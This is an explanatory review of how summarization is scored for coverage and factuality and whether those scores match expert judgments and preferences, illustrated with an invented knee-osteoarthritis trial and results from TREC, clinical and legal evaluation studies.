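# Do coverage and factuality scores predict which generated summaries experts prefer?

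## What coverage, factuality and expert preference mean

Automatic summarization uses a computer program to turn a long text, or several texts, into a short one that keeps the key information. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write summaries of news stories, medical research, court documents and meetings. Researchers usually compare these summaries by scoring them, commonly for coverage, which is how much of the important content a summary keeps, and factuality, which is whether the source supports its statements. A reader can also compare summaries without scores, by choosing the better one. Experiments are needed to show whether that choice follows the scores, though this seems more likely when the reader knows the subject.

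Summaries can rank differently on coverage, factuality and expert preference, as an invented example shows. Suppose 420 adults with knee osteoarthritis join a trial at six clinics. Researchers randomly assign half of them to twelve weeks of supervised exercise classes and the other half to their usual care. When the classes end, the exercise group's pain scores are 14 points lower than the other group's, on a scale from 0 to 100. A year later the two groups no longer differ. Here are two summaries of the trial.

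> Summary A: In a randomized trial of 420 people with knee osteoarthritis at eight clinics, those assigned to 12 weeks of supervised exercise had pain scores 14 points lower (on a 0–100 scale) at the end of treatment than those assigned to usual care. The difference did not last to the one-year follow-up.

> Summary B: Twelve weeks of exercise classes eased the pain of knee osteoarthritis. When the classes ended, people who had attended them were in less pain than people who had received their usual care.

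A reader of this trial needs to know who the patients were, which treatments the researchers compared, that pain was lower when the classes ended, and that the difference had disappeared a year later. Summary A includes all four points and Summary B includes three, so A scores higher on coverage. But A gives the number of clinics as eight when there were six, and everything in B matches the source, so B scores higher on factuality.

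A doctor's preference between the two summaries is a separate question. A family doctor with two minutes between appointments may well choose B because it takes only one reading to understand. A doctor who writes treatment guidelines would probably choose A despite its error about the clinics. But B omits the point most likely to change the advice a patient gets, and nobody who reads only B can tell that it is missing.

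### The terms

Terms in this field don't have settled definitions. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) gives the example of three papers that all report "fluency". One defines it as grammatical writing, another as grammatical writing with correct logic, and the third hardly defines it. Definitions of coverage and factuality vary too, so it helps to look at what judges were told to assess.

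The source is the text, or set of texts, that a summary condenses. A reference summary is a human-written summary of the same source that researchers use as a standard for the generated ones. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, used news articles whose references were bullet points written to accompany them. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, used the single sentence with which a BBC journalist had introduced each story. A good summary might share few words with either kind of reference. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, a review of how researchers have tested text-generating programs since 1990, also points out that a human reference is a poor standard for a program that may write better than the human did.

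Coverage is the share of the important content of a source, or of a list of required points, that a summary contains. Clinical studies often call it completeness. Measuring it requires someone to decide what is important. A rubric for news summaries in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) lists headline facts, primary actors, core events, outcomes and "key qualifiers". The one-year result missing from Summary B would count as a key qualifier. "Relevance" sounds similar to coverage but can mean something different. Fabbri and colleagues defined it as the selection of important content and told judges to mark down redundant or excess information, so a long, rambling summary could have full coverage and poor relevance.

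Factuality, also called faithfulness, factual consistency or correctness, is whether the source supports the statements in a summary. A true statement can still fail this test. In an example from Maynez and colleagues, a journalist's one-sentence summary correctly dates a London mayoral election to 2016, but the article never mentions the year. Maynez and colleagues would allow such additions where they are true and improve the summary. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, likewise object that checking against the source alone puts helpful background knowledge in the same category as invention. For a medical trial, though, there is some case for the stricter test, because a true statement that the trial did not establish still misrepresents the trial.

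Coverage and factuality are easiest to confuse when a summary omits information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the full instructions for a language model that checks clinical notes against a transcript. The model must not flag information as an error if it is in the transcript but missing from the note, so Summary B would pass. An alternative wording in the same paper counts clinically significant omissions as errors. Summary B would probably fail under that wording, because the factuality check would then also measure part of coverage.

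*Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (Hsu, Mei and Wang, 2025) mixes coverage and factuality in a subtler way. Its experts rated factuality by whether a summary accurately reflects the meaning and details of the key claim in a source abstract. Most definitions start from a statement in the summary, but this one starts from a claim in the source and doesn't specify how to score a summary that omits that claim.

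Clarity is how easily a reader can follow the writing. The rubric in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* includes grammar, coherence, logical flow and whether the reader can tell what each "it" or "they" refers to. Hsu and colleagues asked separate questions about which of two summaries was more clearly written, which was more complex, and which the expert understood better.

Judges can rate any of these properties on a scale, commonly from 1 to 5. Some scales define each score. In the 0-to-5 rubric of *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, a summary can score 4 for coverage with one major point missing, and 4 for faithfulness with minor unsupported details that leave the main facts intact. Under this rubric, Summary A scores 5 for coverage and 4 for faithfulness, while Summary B scores 4 for coverage and 5 for faithfulness. Their totals are equal, but few doctors would consider the two summaries interchangeable.

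Preference is a reader's overall choice between summaries, as distinct from a rating of one property. It is usually recorded by pairwise comparison, in which a judge sees two summaries of the same material and picks one. Hsu and colleagues asked their experts, "Which summary do you prefer overall?" The experts could answer A, B or about the same, and did not know which system had produced which summary. Such an open question lets readers weigh clarity against completeness as their work requires, but their answers don't show how they weighed them. Liu and colleagues also warn that one overall judgment can mix fluent writing with informative content.

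Here, an expert is a judge with training in the subject of the text. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024) observe in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* that most studies instead use the word for people with experience in summarization or language processing. Fabbri and colleagues used three experts of this kind, two who had written academic papers on summarization and one who had written a senior thesis on it. Hsu and colleagues hired six experts who had graduate degrees in biomedicine, biology, microbiology or neuroscience and experience reading medical literature. People with that background are better placed to see why a missing one-year result matters.

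### From a computed score to a useful summary

An automatic metric is a program that scores a summary without a human reading it. Dai and colleagues call the score a proxy, a number that stands in for quality or one aspect of it. How good a proxy it is depends on four things, each linked to the next.

| Link | What it records | In the knee example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic metric | A number that a program computes from the texts | A computed coverage score for each summary |
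| Expert rating of the same property | A specialist's mark for that property alone | A doctor's mark for coverage, with the trial report to hand |
| Expert preference | The specialist's overall choice | The summary the doctor would rather have |
| Usefulness for a task | How well a reader does a job with the summary | The advice the doctor then gives about exercise |

A metric's score may differ from an expert's rating. A program that matches words could deny Summary A credit for the one-year result because A uses "not sustained" where the trial report uses "no longer differ", even though a doctor would give the credit. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024), a survey of evaluation practice, cautions against treating text-similarity scores as if they were human ratings.

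The rating may not match the preference. The family doctor can agree that Summary A covers more and still choose B. Belz and colleagues distinguish the quality that an evaluation assesses from how it assesses it, for instance one system at a time or several side by side. A study that compares coverage ratings on a scale with preferences from pairwise comparisons changes both the quality and the method, so some of the disagreement may come from the change of method.

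The summary an expert prefers may not be the most useful one. The doctor who chose B may tell a patient that a course of classes will bring lasting relief. *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2020) distinguishes intrinsic evaluation, which looks at the summary itself, from extrinsic evaluation, which looks at what happens when somebody uses the summary for a task. Usefulness also varies with the reader. *Information Satisfaction* (Cachola, Kriz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a paper on mRNA vaccines. A biomedical researcher may need its methods and statistics, while a family doctor may need the guidance for patients and the contraindications. A fluent and accurate summary can leave out what either reader needs, even when a rough one includes it.

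A metric can fail to predict experts' preferences for two reasons, which have different remedies. If the metric does not match experts' ratings of coverage, a better program may solve the problem. If experts rate one summary higher on coverage but prefer another, no improvement in the program will help, because something other than coverage decides their choice. The two failures can also hide each other. A faulty "coverage" metric that in practice rewarded short sentences would score Summary B higher, and the family doctor would choose Summary B too, so the metric would predict the preference correctly without having measured coverage.

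A study can tell these cases apart only if it collects metric scores, ratings and preferences for the same summaries. Many studies test only one connection between such measures. The benchmarks that Dai and colleagues review mostly compare metrics with human ratings of particular qualities and leave out how a summary affects any later task. *Is Summary Useful or Not?* (2023) looks at later tasks, but it relates them directly to automatic metrics. Reiter notes that researchers very rarely measure what happens when people use a system in real work.

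Papers on text generation often don't say which quality a metric is meant to capture, so readers can't tell which expert rating it should match. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,334 such papers from 2020 to 2025. A language model served as the judge in 679 of them, and 254 of those compared its verdicts with human ones. In a sample of 50 papers that used automatic metrics, only 21% to 36% of the mentions of a metric specified the quality it was meant to capture.

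### Why the scores became standard and why preference matters

Scores of this kind are fairly recent. Reiter counts 25 papers at a 1990 conference on natural language generation (building programs that write text), none of which included a structured, quantitative test of a hypothesis. By 2010, reviewers expected summarization papers to report ROUGE, a metric that counts the words and phrases a generated summary shares with a reference summary. Yang and colleagues find automatic metrics in about 95% of the papers they reviewed, while the proportion that included any human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025.

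Dai and colleagues attribute the popularity of metrics to their low cost, ease of use, speed and repeatability. Hsu and colleagues, by contrast, paid six experts $25 an hour for 105 hours, or about $2,600, to judge summaries on 30 medical topics. Evaluating a new model would mean paying again, whereas a program can rescore everything in minutes. *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (2022), which examines how practitioners evaluate systems, adds that human studies can delay a product or a publication, and that automatic results often determine which systems get a human evaluation. A system with low scores may therefore never reach experts, even if they would have liked its summaries.

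The scores are also objective in the sense that the same program gives the same text the same score every time, which a panel of doctors will not do. But this repeatability doesn't show that the scores measure quality. Yang and colleagues suggest that speed and determinism help keep the older metrics in use even where it is doubtful that they match quality.

Preference matters because people act on it. A hospital or a publisher that tries two summarization tools will tend to keep the one its staff would rather read. Public leaderboards rank language models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Developers also train models on such choices. Fabbri and colleagues describe a 2019 project that trained a language model on people's picks of the best of four summaries. Metrics can also serve as the training signal, as Dai and colleagues note. If metrics and preferences disagree, readers would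 get more summaries like A from a model trained on coverage and more like B from one trained on the choices of busy readers.

### The question in testable form

A researcher can test whether a score predicts preference by showing experts many pairs of summaries, each pair on the same material, and recording which summary they choose. Other judges, or a program, score every summary for coverage and factuality without knowing the choices. If coverage predicts preference, the experts will choose the summary with higher coverage clearly more than half the time. If they choose it about half the time, coverage doesn't predict their preference, and if they choose it less often than that, they tend to prefer summaries with lower coverage. The same test applies to factuality, and the result may differ.

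When a program scores the summaries, the researcher also needs experts to rate the same summaries for coverage and factuality. Otherwise, if the scores predict preferences poorly, that could mean that the program measured coverage badly or that the experts cared more about something else. How much the summaries differ also matters. An expert who would never accept a summary that left out half the findings may ignore coverage when two summaries differ by a single detail.

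## How coverage is scored

To score coverage, an evaluator first has to decide what a complete summary would contain. Some methods take a reference summary as the standard, and others use a list of points from a reference or from the sources themselves. Suppose a specialist writes this reference for the knee trial:

> Reference: Twelve weeks of exercise reduced pain in people with knee osteoarthritis. At the end, they had less pain than people who received usual care, but a year later the two groups no longer differed.

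Summary A (51 words) is more detailed and includes the one-year result, which the plainer Summary B (32 words) omits. Which summary scores higher depends on the scoring method.

### Word overlap with a reference

ROUGE, the word-matching metric from 2004, has several versions. ROUGE-1 recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the summary. ROUGE-2 recall is the same measure for pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. Many papers report an F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the summary's words that also occur in the reference.

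The reference above has 34 words. Summary B contains 20 of them, a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.59, and Summary A contains 18, a recall of 0.53. B scores higher even though only A covers all of the reference's content. A gets no credit for "12" where the reference has "twelve", or for "did not last" where it has "no longer differed". Every word counts equally, so matching "who" raises B's score as much as matching "knee".

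### Content units and their weights

The Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004, compares the content of summaries instead of their words. Annotators read several human summaries of the same source and mark each unit of content, however it is worded. A unit's weight is the number of human summaries that contain it. If four specialists summarize the knee trial, and all four mention that the benefit had gone after a year but only one gives the length of the program, the first unit weighs 4 and the second weighs 1. A summary's score is the total weight of its units, divided by the highest total that a summary with the same number of units could reach.

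The Pyramid method assumes that the facts most people mention are the most important. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *DoGMaTiQ*, using reports that programs had written from news articles in several languages. From one pool of candidate questions that a good report should answer, they chose 20 per topic in different ways. They then checked whether the resulting scores ranked 59 systems in the same order as scores based on human-written questions. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Choosing the questions that came up most often gave 0.54, choosing at random gave 0.59, and using a classifier trained on 19 criteria, such as how well a question fits the reader's goal, gave 0.73. This suggests that counting mentions is a poor substitute for considering what the reader needs. It doesn't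 refute the Pyramid method, because repetition in news articles is a weaker sign of importance than repetition in summaries, whose writers have already selected what matters.

### Atomic content units

Collecting several references for every source is expensive. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, simplified the Pyramid method to one reference and unweighted units. An atomic content unit, or ACU, consists of one elementary fact from the reference and the minimum of other information needed to understand it. A fact is elementary if splitting it further would not make the annotator's job any less ambiguous, though the paper concedes that a practical definition may be impossible. The researchers wrote the units themselves, starting with the main clause of each sentence. Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test then marked each unit as present in or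 absent from each generated summary. The score is

f = matched units / all units.

The knee reference might give six units.

| Unit | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise reduced pain | Present | Present |
| The patients had knee osteoarthritis | Present | Present |
| The exercise lasted twelve weeks | Present | Present |
| The other group received usual care | Present | Present |
| The exercise group had less pain at the end | Present | Present |
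| The groups no longer differed a year later | Present | Absent |
| Score f | 6/6 = 1.00 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

A now wins, but it is also much longer. An extra sentence can add matched units and can never remove any, so a system can raise f simply by writing more, and a copy of the whole source would score close to 1. For this reason Liu, Fabbri and colleagues also define a length-normalized score,

f × exp(min(0, (1 − |s|/|r|)/α)),

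where |s| and |r| are the word counts of the summary and the reference, and α is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. If the summary is no longer than the reference, the exponent is 0 and f stays as it was. If the summary is longer, the exponent is negative and f shrinks. A smaller α makes the penalty harsher.

With α = 2, Summary A is 51/34 = 1.5 times as long as the reference, so the exponent is (1 − 1.5)/2 = −0.25, the multiplier is 0.78, and the score falls from 1.00 to 0.78. Summary B is shorter than the reference and keeps its score of 0.83, so B is ahead again, even without the one-year result. With α = 3, A would score 0.85 and stay ahead.

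Liu, Fabbri and colleagues chose α so that the normalized scores in their data would not correlate with length. All 12 news summarization systems they compared wrote more than the references, which averaged 55 words. GSum averaged 78 words and matched 44.5% of the units, while GLOBAL averaged 56 words and matched 36.4%. After normalization, the two scored 34.9 and 34.1. But this way of setting α assumes that systems with longer summaries are no better overall, and a reader who wants detail might disagree. The paper recommends treating length as a separate aspect of quality.

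The crowd workers agreed well on which units were present in a text, with an alpha of 0.75, compared with 0.66 and 0.49 among crowd workers in two earlier projects. This doesn't show that people would agree on which units belong on the list.

### Nuggets, rubrics and partial credit

When a program writes from many documents, there may be no reference summary. This is the case in the Retrieval-Augmented Generation track of TREC, a yearly evaluation organized by the US standards institute NIST. Programs in this track search a large collection and write a cited answer to a question. The units for scoring coverage are called nuggets, and they come from the relevant documents. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that goes back to 2003. An assessor lists the facts a good answer should contain and labels each one vital (the answer must have it)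 or okay (worthwhile but not essential). The assessor then reads each answer and marks every nugget as fully supported, partially supported or not supported.

The track's main score, strict vital recall, is the number of fully supported vital nuggets divided by the total number of vital nuggets, so partial support earns no credit. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) also defines more lenient versions, in which partial support earns half a point or an okay nugget counts half as much as a vital one.

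These choices matter a good deal. One question in the 2024 track asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. For one answer to it, Pradeep and colleagues print the verdicts on five nuggets from a list written by the language model GPT-4o and five from a list edited by a NIST assessor. GPT-4o checked the answer against its own list, and the assessor checked it against the edited one. The scores below follow from those verdicts.

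| Score on the five printed nuggets | GPT-4o's list | Assessor's list |
|---|---|---|
| Vital only, strict | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| All, strict | 2/5 = 0.40 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| All, half credit for partial support | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1/5 = 0.20 |

The complete lists were longer, so the real scores would vary less, but which of the two lists gives the higher score depends on whether okay nuggets count. Scores also depend on the size of the unit being counted. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) groups nuggets under the parts of a question and counts a part as covered if the answer fully supports at least one of its nuggets. The best system in the manual evaluation covered 70% of the parts but only 39% of the vital nuggets.

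A rubric works similarly, but lists requirements for a good answer instead of facts from the documents. In 2026, TREC used human-written rubrics for one batch of questions and nuggets for another.

### What the number leaves out

Coverage scores don't account for differences between readers. In the ACU table, the one-year result and the length of the program each count for a sixth of the score. A guideline writer would rank the result far higher, while a physiotherapist planning classes may care more about the program's length. Vital and okay labels help, but they record one person's view of what matters. Even specialists in the same field differ. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two board-certified clinicians independently reviewed 250 possible omissions from 25 generated summaries of hospital stays. Of these, 141 were considered clinically meaningful by at least one clinician, but only 71 by both.

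Some researchers define the importance of information by the consequences of leaving it out. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, a study of medical chatbots, lists several definitions of completeness. One of these, quoted from earlier work (2026), counts missing information as an omission only if its absence could harm the patient. Cachola and colleagues instead ask a language model what a reader with a given role and query would need, then calculate the share of those needs that a summary meets. With this measure, called "Persona Recall", the same summary could score differently for the guideline writer and the physiotherapist.

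The formulas also don't account for what the reader already knows. A doctor who referred patients to the knee trial already knows that they had osteoarthritis, but a summary still gets a sixth of its score for saying so. The formulas don't measure the order of statements or the connections between them, so Summary A would keep its f of 1.00 if someone split it into six disconnected statements, with the one-year result first and the treatment last. They don't measure reading effort either, so a unit counts the same in a 60-word sentence as in an eight-word one.

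Coverage also doesn't penalize most errors. The reference for the knee trial doesn't mention the number of clinics, so A's mistake about it doesn't lower A's score. Extra material doesn't lower the score either. For another TREC track in 2025, *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) reports that assessors checked 24,399 sentences from generated reports and found that 9,485 mentioned at least one nugget. The other 61% didn't affect nugget coverage, though a reader would still have to read them.

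### When the list is wrong

A poor reference can give the worse summary a higher score. If the specialist had left out the one-year result, A and B would both have matched five units out of five, and the length penalty would have lowered A's score for including it. Careless splitting also distorts the score. The first and fifth units in the table overlap, so a summary that reports less pain at the end gets credit twice. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by writing nuggets as questions with sets of acceptable answers. "305 feet" and "93 meters" are then two answers to one question about the height of the Statue of Liberty, whereas they might count as two facts in a list of statements.

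The choice of nugget list can change coverage scores substantially, as in TREC's 2026 results. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports official scores for 25 questions on which NIST used both human-written and automatically generated nuggets. The same language model checked the reports against both lists. The track's median strict vital score was 0.49 with the human-written nuggets and 0.16 with the automatic ones. One of the team's systems, brief-hybrid, dropped only from 0.69 to 0.64, but another, owa-glm5, dropped from 0.55 to 0.29. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) reports that a competing system fell from 0.46 to 0.08. The human-written lists had no vital nuggets for two of the 25 questions, so no system could score above 0.92 with them.

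Length may be part of the explanation. Zendel and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.72 between a report's length and its coverage under the automatic nuggets, and 0.42 for the 17 questions with human-written rubrics. They caution that the systems with longer reports also differed in other ways, so length alone may not have caused the higher coverage.

### Automatic lists and automatic checking

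Programs can write the list of nuggets or check summaries against it. Pradeep and colleagues found that assessors needed about two and a half hours to write the nuggets for one question, or about an hour to edit a list that GPT-4o had drafted. Across 45 sets of answers, fully automatic scores ranked the systems much as the assessors did, with a τ of 0.89 when assessors edited drafted nuggets and 0.73 when they wrote their own. Agreement on individual questions was much weaker, with an average τ of 0.49 for edited nuggets. This rose to 0.66 when people supplied the list and GPT-4o only did the checking.

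Strong agreement across systems can also be misleading if many of the systems are bad, because any sensible score will rank those last. Li and colleagues cite an analysis in which τ was 0.89 across 75 systems but 0.51 among the top 20. In their own tests, fully automatic scoring reached 0.51 against fully manual scoring. Having people write the questions while keeping the checking automatic raised this only to 0.58, so most of the disagreement remained. They also found that using the same model family to write questions and reports inflated scores. Ten systems that used Llama to plan their reports around nuggets did suspiciously well when Llama wrote the questions.

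For single-reference summaries, people still seem to write better lists of atomic content units (ACUs) than models do. In *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) trained one model to write ACUs and another to check summaries against them. Among summaries of the same news article, the correlation (τ) between the checker's scores and human ACU scores was 0.56 with model-written units and 0.65 with human-written ones.

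Automatic checkers can be stricter or more lenient than human assessors. GPT-4o was somewhat stricter in 2024. In 2025, the newer GPT-4.1 checked the same edited nuggets as the assessors and gave higher scores to all 20 systems that Upadhyay and colleagues list in their manual results. The top system rose from 0.39 to 0.48, and the runner-up overtook it, rising from 0.37 to 0.50. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, also found leniency. On points where two annotators agreed, 87% to 94% of a model's errors came from accepting something they had rejected. *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (2026) reports that model-made links between documents and nuggets included about 90% of the links that people accepted, but about 31% of the model's links were wrong.

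Checking a summary against a list of facts still seems to work better than judging it without one. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that models were poor at noticing omissions when asked to judge a clinical note as a whole, and that they improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note.

### Do the scores match experts' ratings of coverage?

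Most of these comparisons use crowd workers or general assessors, so they don't show whether a specialist would give the same rating. *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) is one of the few papers that test this directly. It scores summaries of long legal opinions by how much they keep of the opinion's arguments, meaning its issues, reasons and conclusions. GPT-4o splits each argument into small facts, and a language model marks every fact as covered, missing or misstated. An argument's score is the share of its facts that the summary covers correctly, and the summary's score is the average over all the arguments.

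Two legal experts had rated 90 generated summaries for coverage on a four-point scale, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.46). Elaraby and Litman removed the three summaries on which the experts differed by more than one point, which raised kappa to 0.61. They then compared the experts' average ratings with several metrics. The table also gives Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.

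| Metric | Kendall's τ | Pearson's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, with GPT-4o as checker | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| FActScore, a factuality metric adapted to coverage | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| SummaC, which tests whether one text implies another (best version) | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| BERTScore, which compares words by meaning | 0.35 | 0.52 |

ARC has the highest correlation with the experts' ratings, but a correlation of 0.59 accounts for only about 35% of the variation in them. It leads ROUGE-1 by 0.05, which could easily be chance with 87 summaries. ARC's result also depends on which model does the checking. Across eight models, Pearson's correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, and the highest came from a small open model rather than GPT-4o. All of the metrics started from arguments that people had already marked as important, so a program that had to find those arguments itself might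 do worse.

Results from one field may not carry over to another. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) compared 14 metrics with human ratings on seven datasets. For coverage of government reports, one version of SummaC had a τ of 0.58, while BERTScore had a τ of −0.46, so it tended to score summaries higher when people rated them lower. Hsu and colleagues also found limited agreement between automatic metrics and their biomedical experts. Apart from the 90 legal summaries, Elaraby and Litman knew of no dataset in which people had rated coverage in such detail.

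## How factuality is scored

Factuality scoring works in the opposite direction from coverage scoring. The evaluator takes each claim in the summary and looks for support in the source, which is something like the Pyramid method in reverse. The basic formula is

factuality = supported claims / all claims.

Summary A of the knee trial makes about ten claims, and only the number of clinics is wrong. Suppose Summary C is identical except that it gives the right number of clinics and says pain scores in the exercise group were 14 points higher than with usual care, when they were 14 points lower.

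| Claims | Summary A | Summary C |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clinics | Eight: unsupported | Six: supported |
| Pain scores at the end, compared with usual care | 14 points lower: supported | 14 points higher: unsupported |
| Eight other claims | All supported | All supported |
| Score | 9/10 = 0.90 | 9/10 = 0.90 |

Summary A's error wouldn't change any patient's care, but a doctor who relied on Summary C might advise patients against a treatment that helps. The two summaries score the same because every claim counts equally.

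The score also depends on how the evaluator divides up the summary. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) points out that the division into claims sets the denominator, so scores from methods that divide texts differently aren't directly comparable. If the evaluator checks whole sentences, the incorrect number of clinics makes one of Summary A's two sentences wrong, and the score falls to 0.50. If the rule is that the source must support everything in the summary, Summary A scores 0. Adding ten more correct claims to Summary A would raise its score to 0.95, even though the mistake would remain.

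### How programs check a claim

One family of metrics uses entailment models, which estimate whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) traces their use on summaries to a 2019 study, which found that models trained on standard entailment data did poorly at judging summaries. SummaC, from 2022, compares every sentence of the summary with every sentence of the source. It keeps the highest score for each summary sentence and averages them. If the best matches for Summary B's two sentences scored 0.9 and 0.7, the summary would score 0.8.

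This method works poorly when the support for one summary sentence is spread over several source sentences. Summary A's first sentence combines the number of patients, the random assignment and the result. No single sentence in the trial description implies all of that, so the summary sentence might score poorly even with the right number of clinics. Another version of SummaC replaces the maximum with a trained component. AlignScore also splits texts and combines the results, but its underlying model was trained to compare texts using 4.7 million examples from 15 datasets, according to *CHI* (2026).

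Other metrics first break the summary into atomic facts. FActScore did this for generated biographies and checked each fact against Wikipedia. FIZZ, a 2024 metric for summaries, scores each fact with an entailment model and keeps the lowest score, so one unsupported fact can give the whole summary a low score. Splitting makes long sentences easier to check, but it can also remove context. For example, "The difference did not last" can't be checked on its own, so the program has to add which difference is meant.

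Question-answering metrics, such as QAGS and QuestEval, use one program to write questions from the summary and another to answer them from the source, then compare those answers with the summary's. For Summary A, the answer to "How many clinics took part?" would be "eight" from the summary and "six" from the source. The metric would miss the error if none of the questions were about the number of clinics.

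The simplest method to set up is to give a language model the source and the summary and ask whether the source supports the summary. Large models are expensive to run on every claim, so researchers have also trained small ones for this job. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, MiniCheck, which was trained on artificial errors and matched GPT-4's accuracy at about a four-hundredth of the cost.

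### Copying, omissions and severity

A metric's scores can match experts' judgments for a poor reason, as an early test with clinicians showed. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023) had a language model of the time summarize the hospital stays of patients with HIV. Six clinicians then checked 29 summaries (245 sentences) against the patients' notes. They marked each medical concept or action as correct, wrong in its details, absent from the notes, or missing details in a way that could mislead, and found a mistake in 18% of them.

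The researchers compared each metric's scores with the share of faulty items in each sentence.

| Measure | Correlation with clinicians' labels |
|---|---|
| Best combination of measures | 0.58 |
| BARTScore, which estimates how likely a language model would be to write the sentence from the source | 0.54 |
| BERTScore | 0.48 |
| Share of words copied from the source | 0.46 |
| SummaC | 0.45 |

Counting copied words predicted the clinicians' labels about as well as SummaC did. The best single metric, BARTScore, accounted for only about 29% of the variation in those labels, and it too seems to have relied on copying. Among the quarter of sentences with the least copying, its correlation with the labels fell to 0.30, while versions trained on clinical text reached 0.42 and 0.43. In the generated summaries, 95% of the words came from the notes, compared with 88% in the clinicians' own summaries.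 A metric that relies on copying could therefore do worse on text that reads more like a clinician's.

Copied text can also be dangerously wrong. One summary repeated the instruction "Rest - as per assessment" from an earlier note, although the patient was gravely ill by discharge. A checker that looks for matching text would count the instruction as supported because it appears in the earlier note.

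The metrics did worst on misleading omissions. One summary reported an admission to the infectious disease service without mentioning that the patient had been spitting up blood. The notes support the statement about the admission, so a method that only checks what the summary contains finds no error. The share of copied words had a correlation of 0.02 with misleading omissions, compared with 0.39 for items absent from the notes.

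The clinicians also labeled errors as critical if they could harm the patient's present or future treatment. They labeled 57% of incorrect details and 37% of missing details as critical. Their reasons usually depended on the patient, so it would be hard to fix the basic formula by giving each type of error a set weight. The correlations in the table give critical and minor errors equal weight.

The study is small and tested only one summarization system, which is now outdated. But it is one of the few to compare factuality metrics with the judgments of people trained in the subject.

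Word matching also did well in a different field. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, tested metrics on 120 hotel "highlights", short generated texts that pick out a hotel's attractions from its description. After excluding crowd workers who failed an attention check, they had 19 to 22 judgments of each highlight. They ranked the highlights by the share of workers who saw an error, and compared this ranking with each metric's. The correlation was 0.63 for word overlap, 0.57 for BERTScore and 0.08 for an older entailment model. Only a newer entailment model did better than word overlap, at 0.67.

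Schmidtová and colleagues recommend word overlap as a quick measure when nothing better is available. This seems reasonable for short texts that stay close to their source, but risky for medical findings. Summary C differs from a correct summary by one word, "higher" instead of "lower", so the two would have almost the same overlap score.

The workers' labels were also a weak standard. In a second round, 124 workers marked the exact words they thought were wrong, and only 24% of them passed the attention checks. Specialists at the travel company reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32. Another 26 had errors with a low or medium business impact, and 2 had errors that seemed likely to lead to claims for compensation or damage the company's reputation. The researchers suspect that workers marked information they couldn't quickly find in a long description. If workers in the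 first round did the same, word overlap may have predicted their labels partly because both depended on finding the same words.

### Scores that rise without better facts

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, examined more directly what the scores depend on. They tested six metrics: QuestEval, SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck, a trained model called UniEval, and a prompt for GPT-4o-mini. They trained a small classifier to predict people's factuality labels from surface features such as word overlap. They called a summary easy if the classifier was confidently right about it, and hard if it was wrong with some confidence. All six metrics did worse on the hard summaries, which suggests that they depend partly on the same features.

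The next test paired summaries that had known errors with versions that a person had corrected. Ramprasad and Wallace also had GPT-4 reword summaries without changing their meaning. A good metric should score a corrected summary higher than the original and a reworded one about the same. Only the GPT-4o-mini prompt did this consistently. QuestEval's scores hardly changed after corrections, and scores from some of the other metrics changed more after rewording than after correction.

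Adding a meaningless phrase such as "the document discusses" to the end of a summary also raised the scores from SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by about 0.10 to 0.15, roughly as much as correcting an error. In one hand-picked example, MiniCheck's score for an unsupported claim about water's "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49. Scores from the GPT-4o-mini prompt were much harder to inflate this way.

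A prompted model may still measure small differences in factuality poorly. *GO FIGURE* (2020) had proposed that a metric's score should fall as the number of errors rises. Gharsallah and colleagues tested whether newer metrics behave this way, using answers to questions instead of summaries. They wrote each answer in five versions, from correct to badly wrong. In one set, the mildest error changed the date the Declaration of Independence was adopted from July 4 to August 5, and in the worst version, the colonies broke away from Spain. Methods that split the answers into claims tracked the decline better than language models that judged each answer as a whole. The test measures how much of an answer is wrong but not how much harm the errors could do.

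### True additions and overstated conclusions

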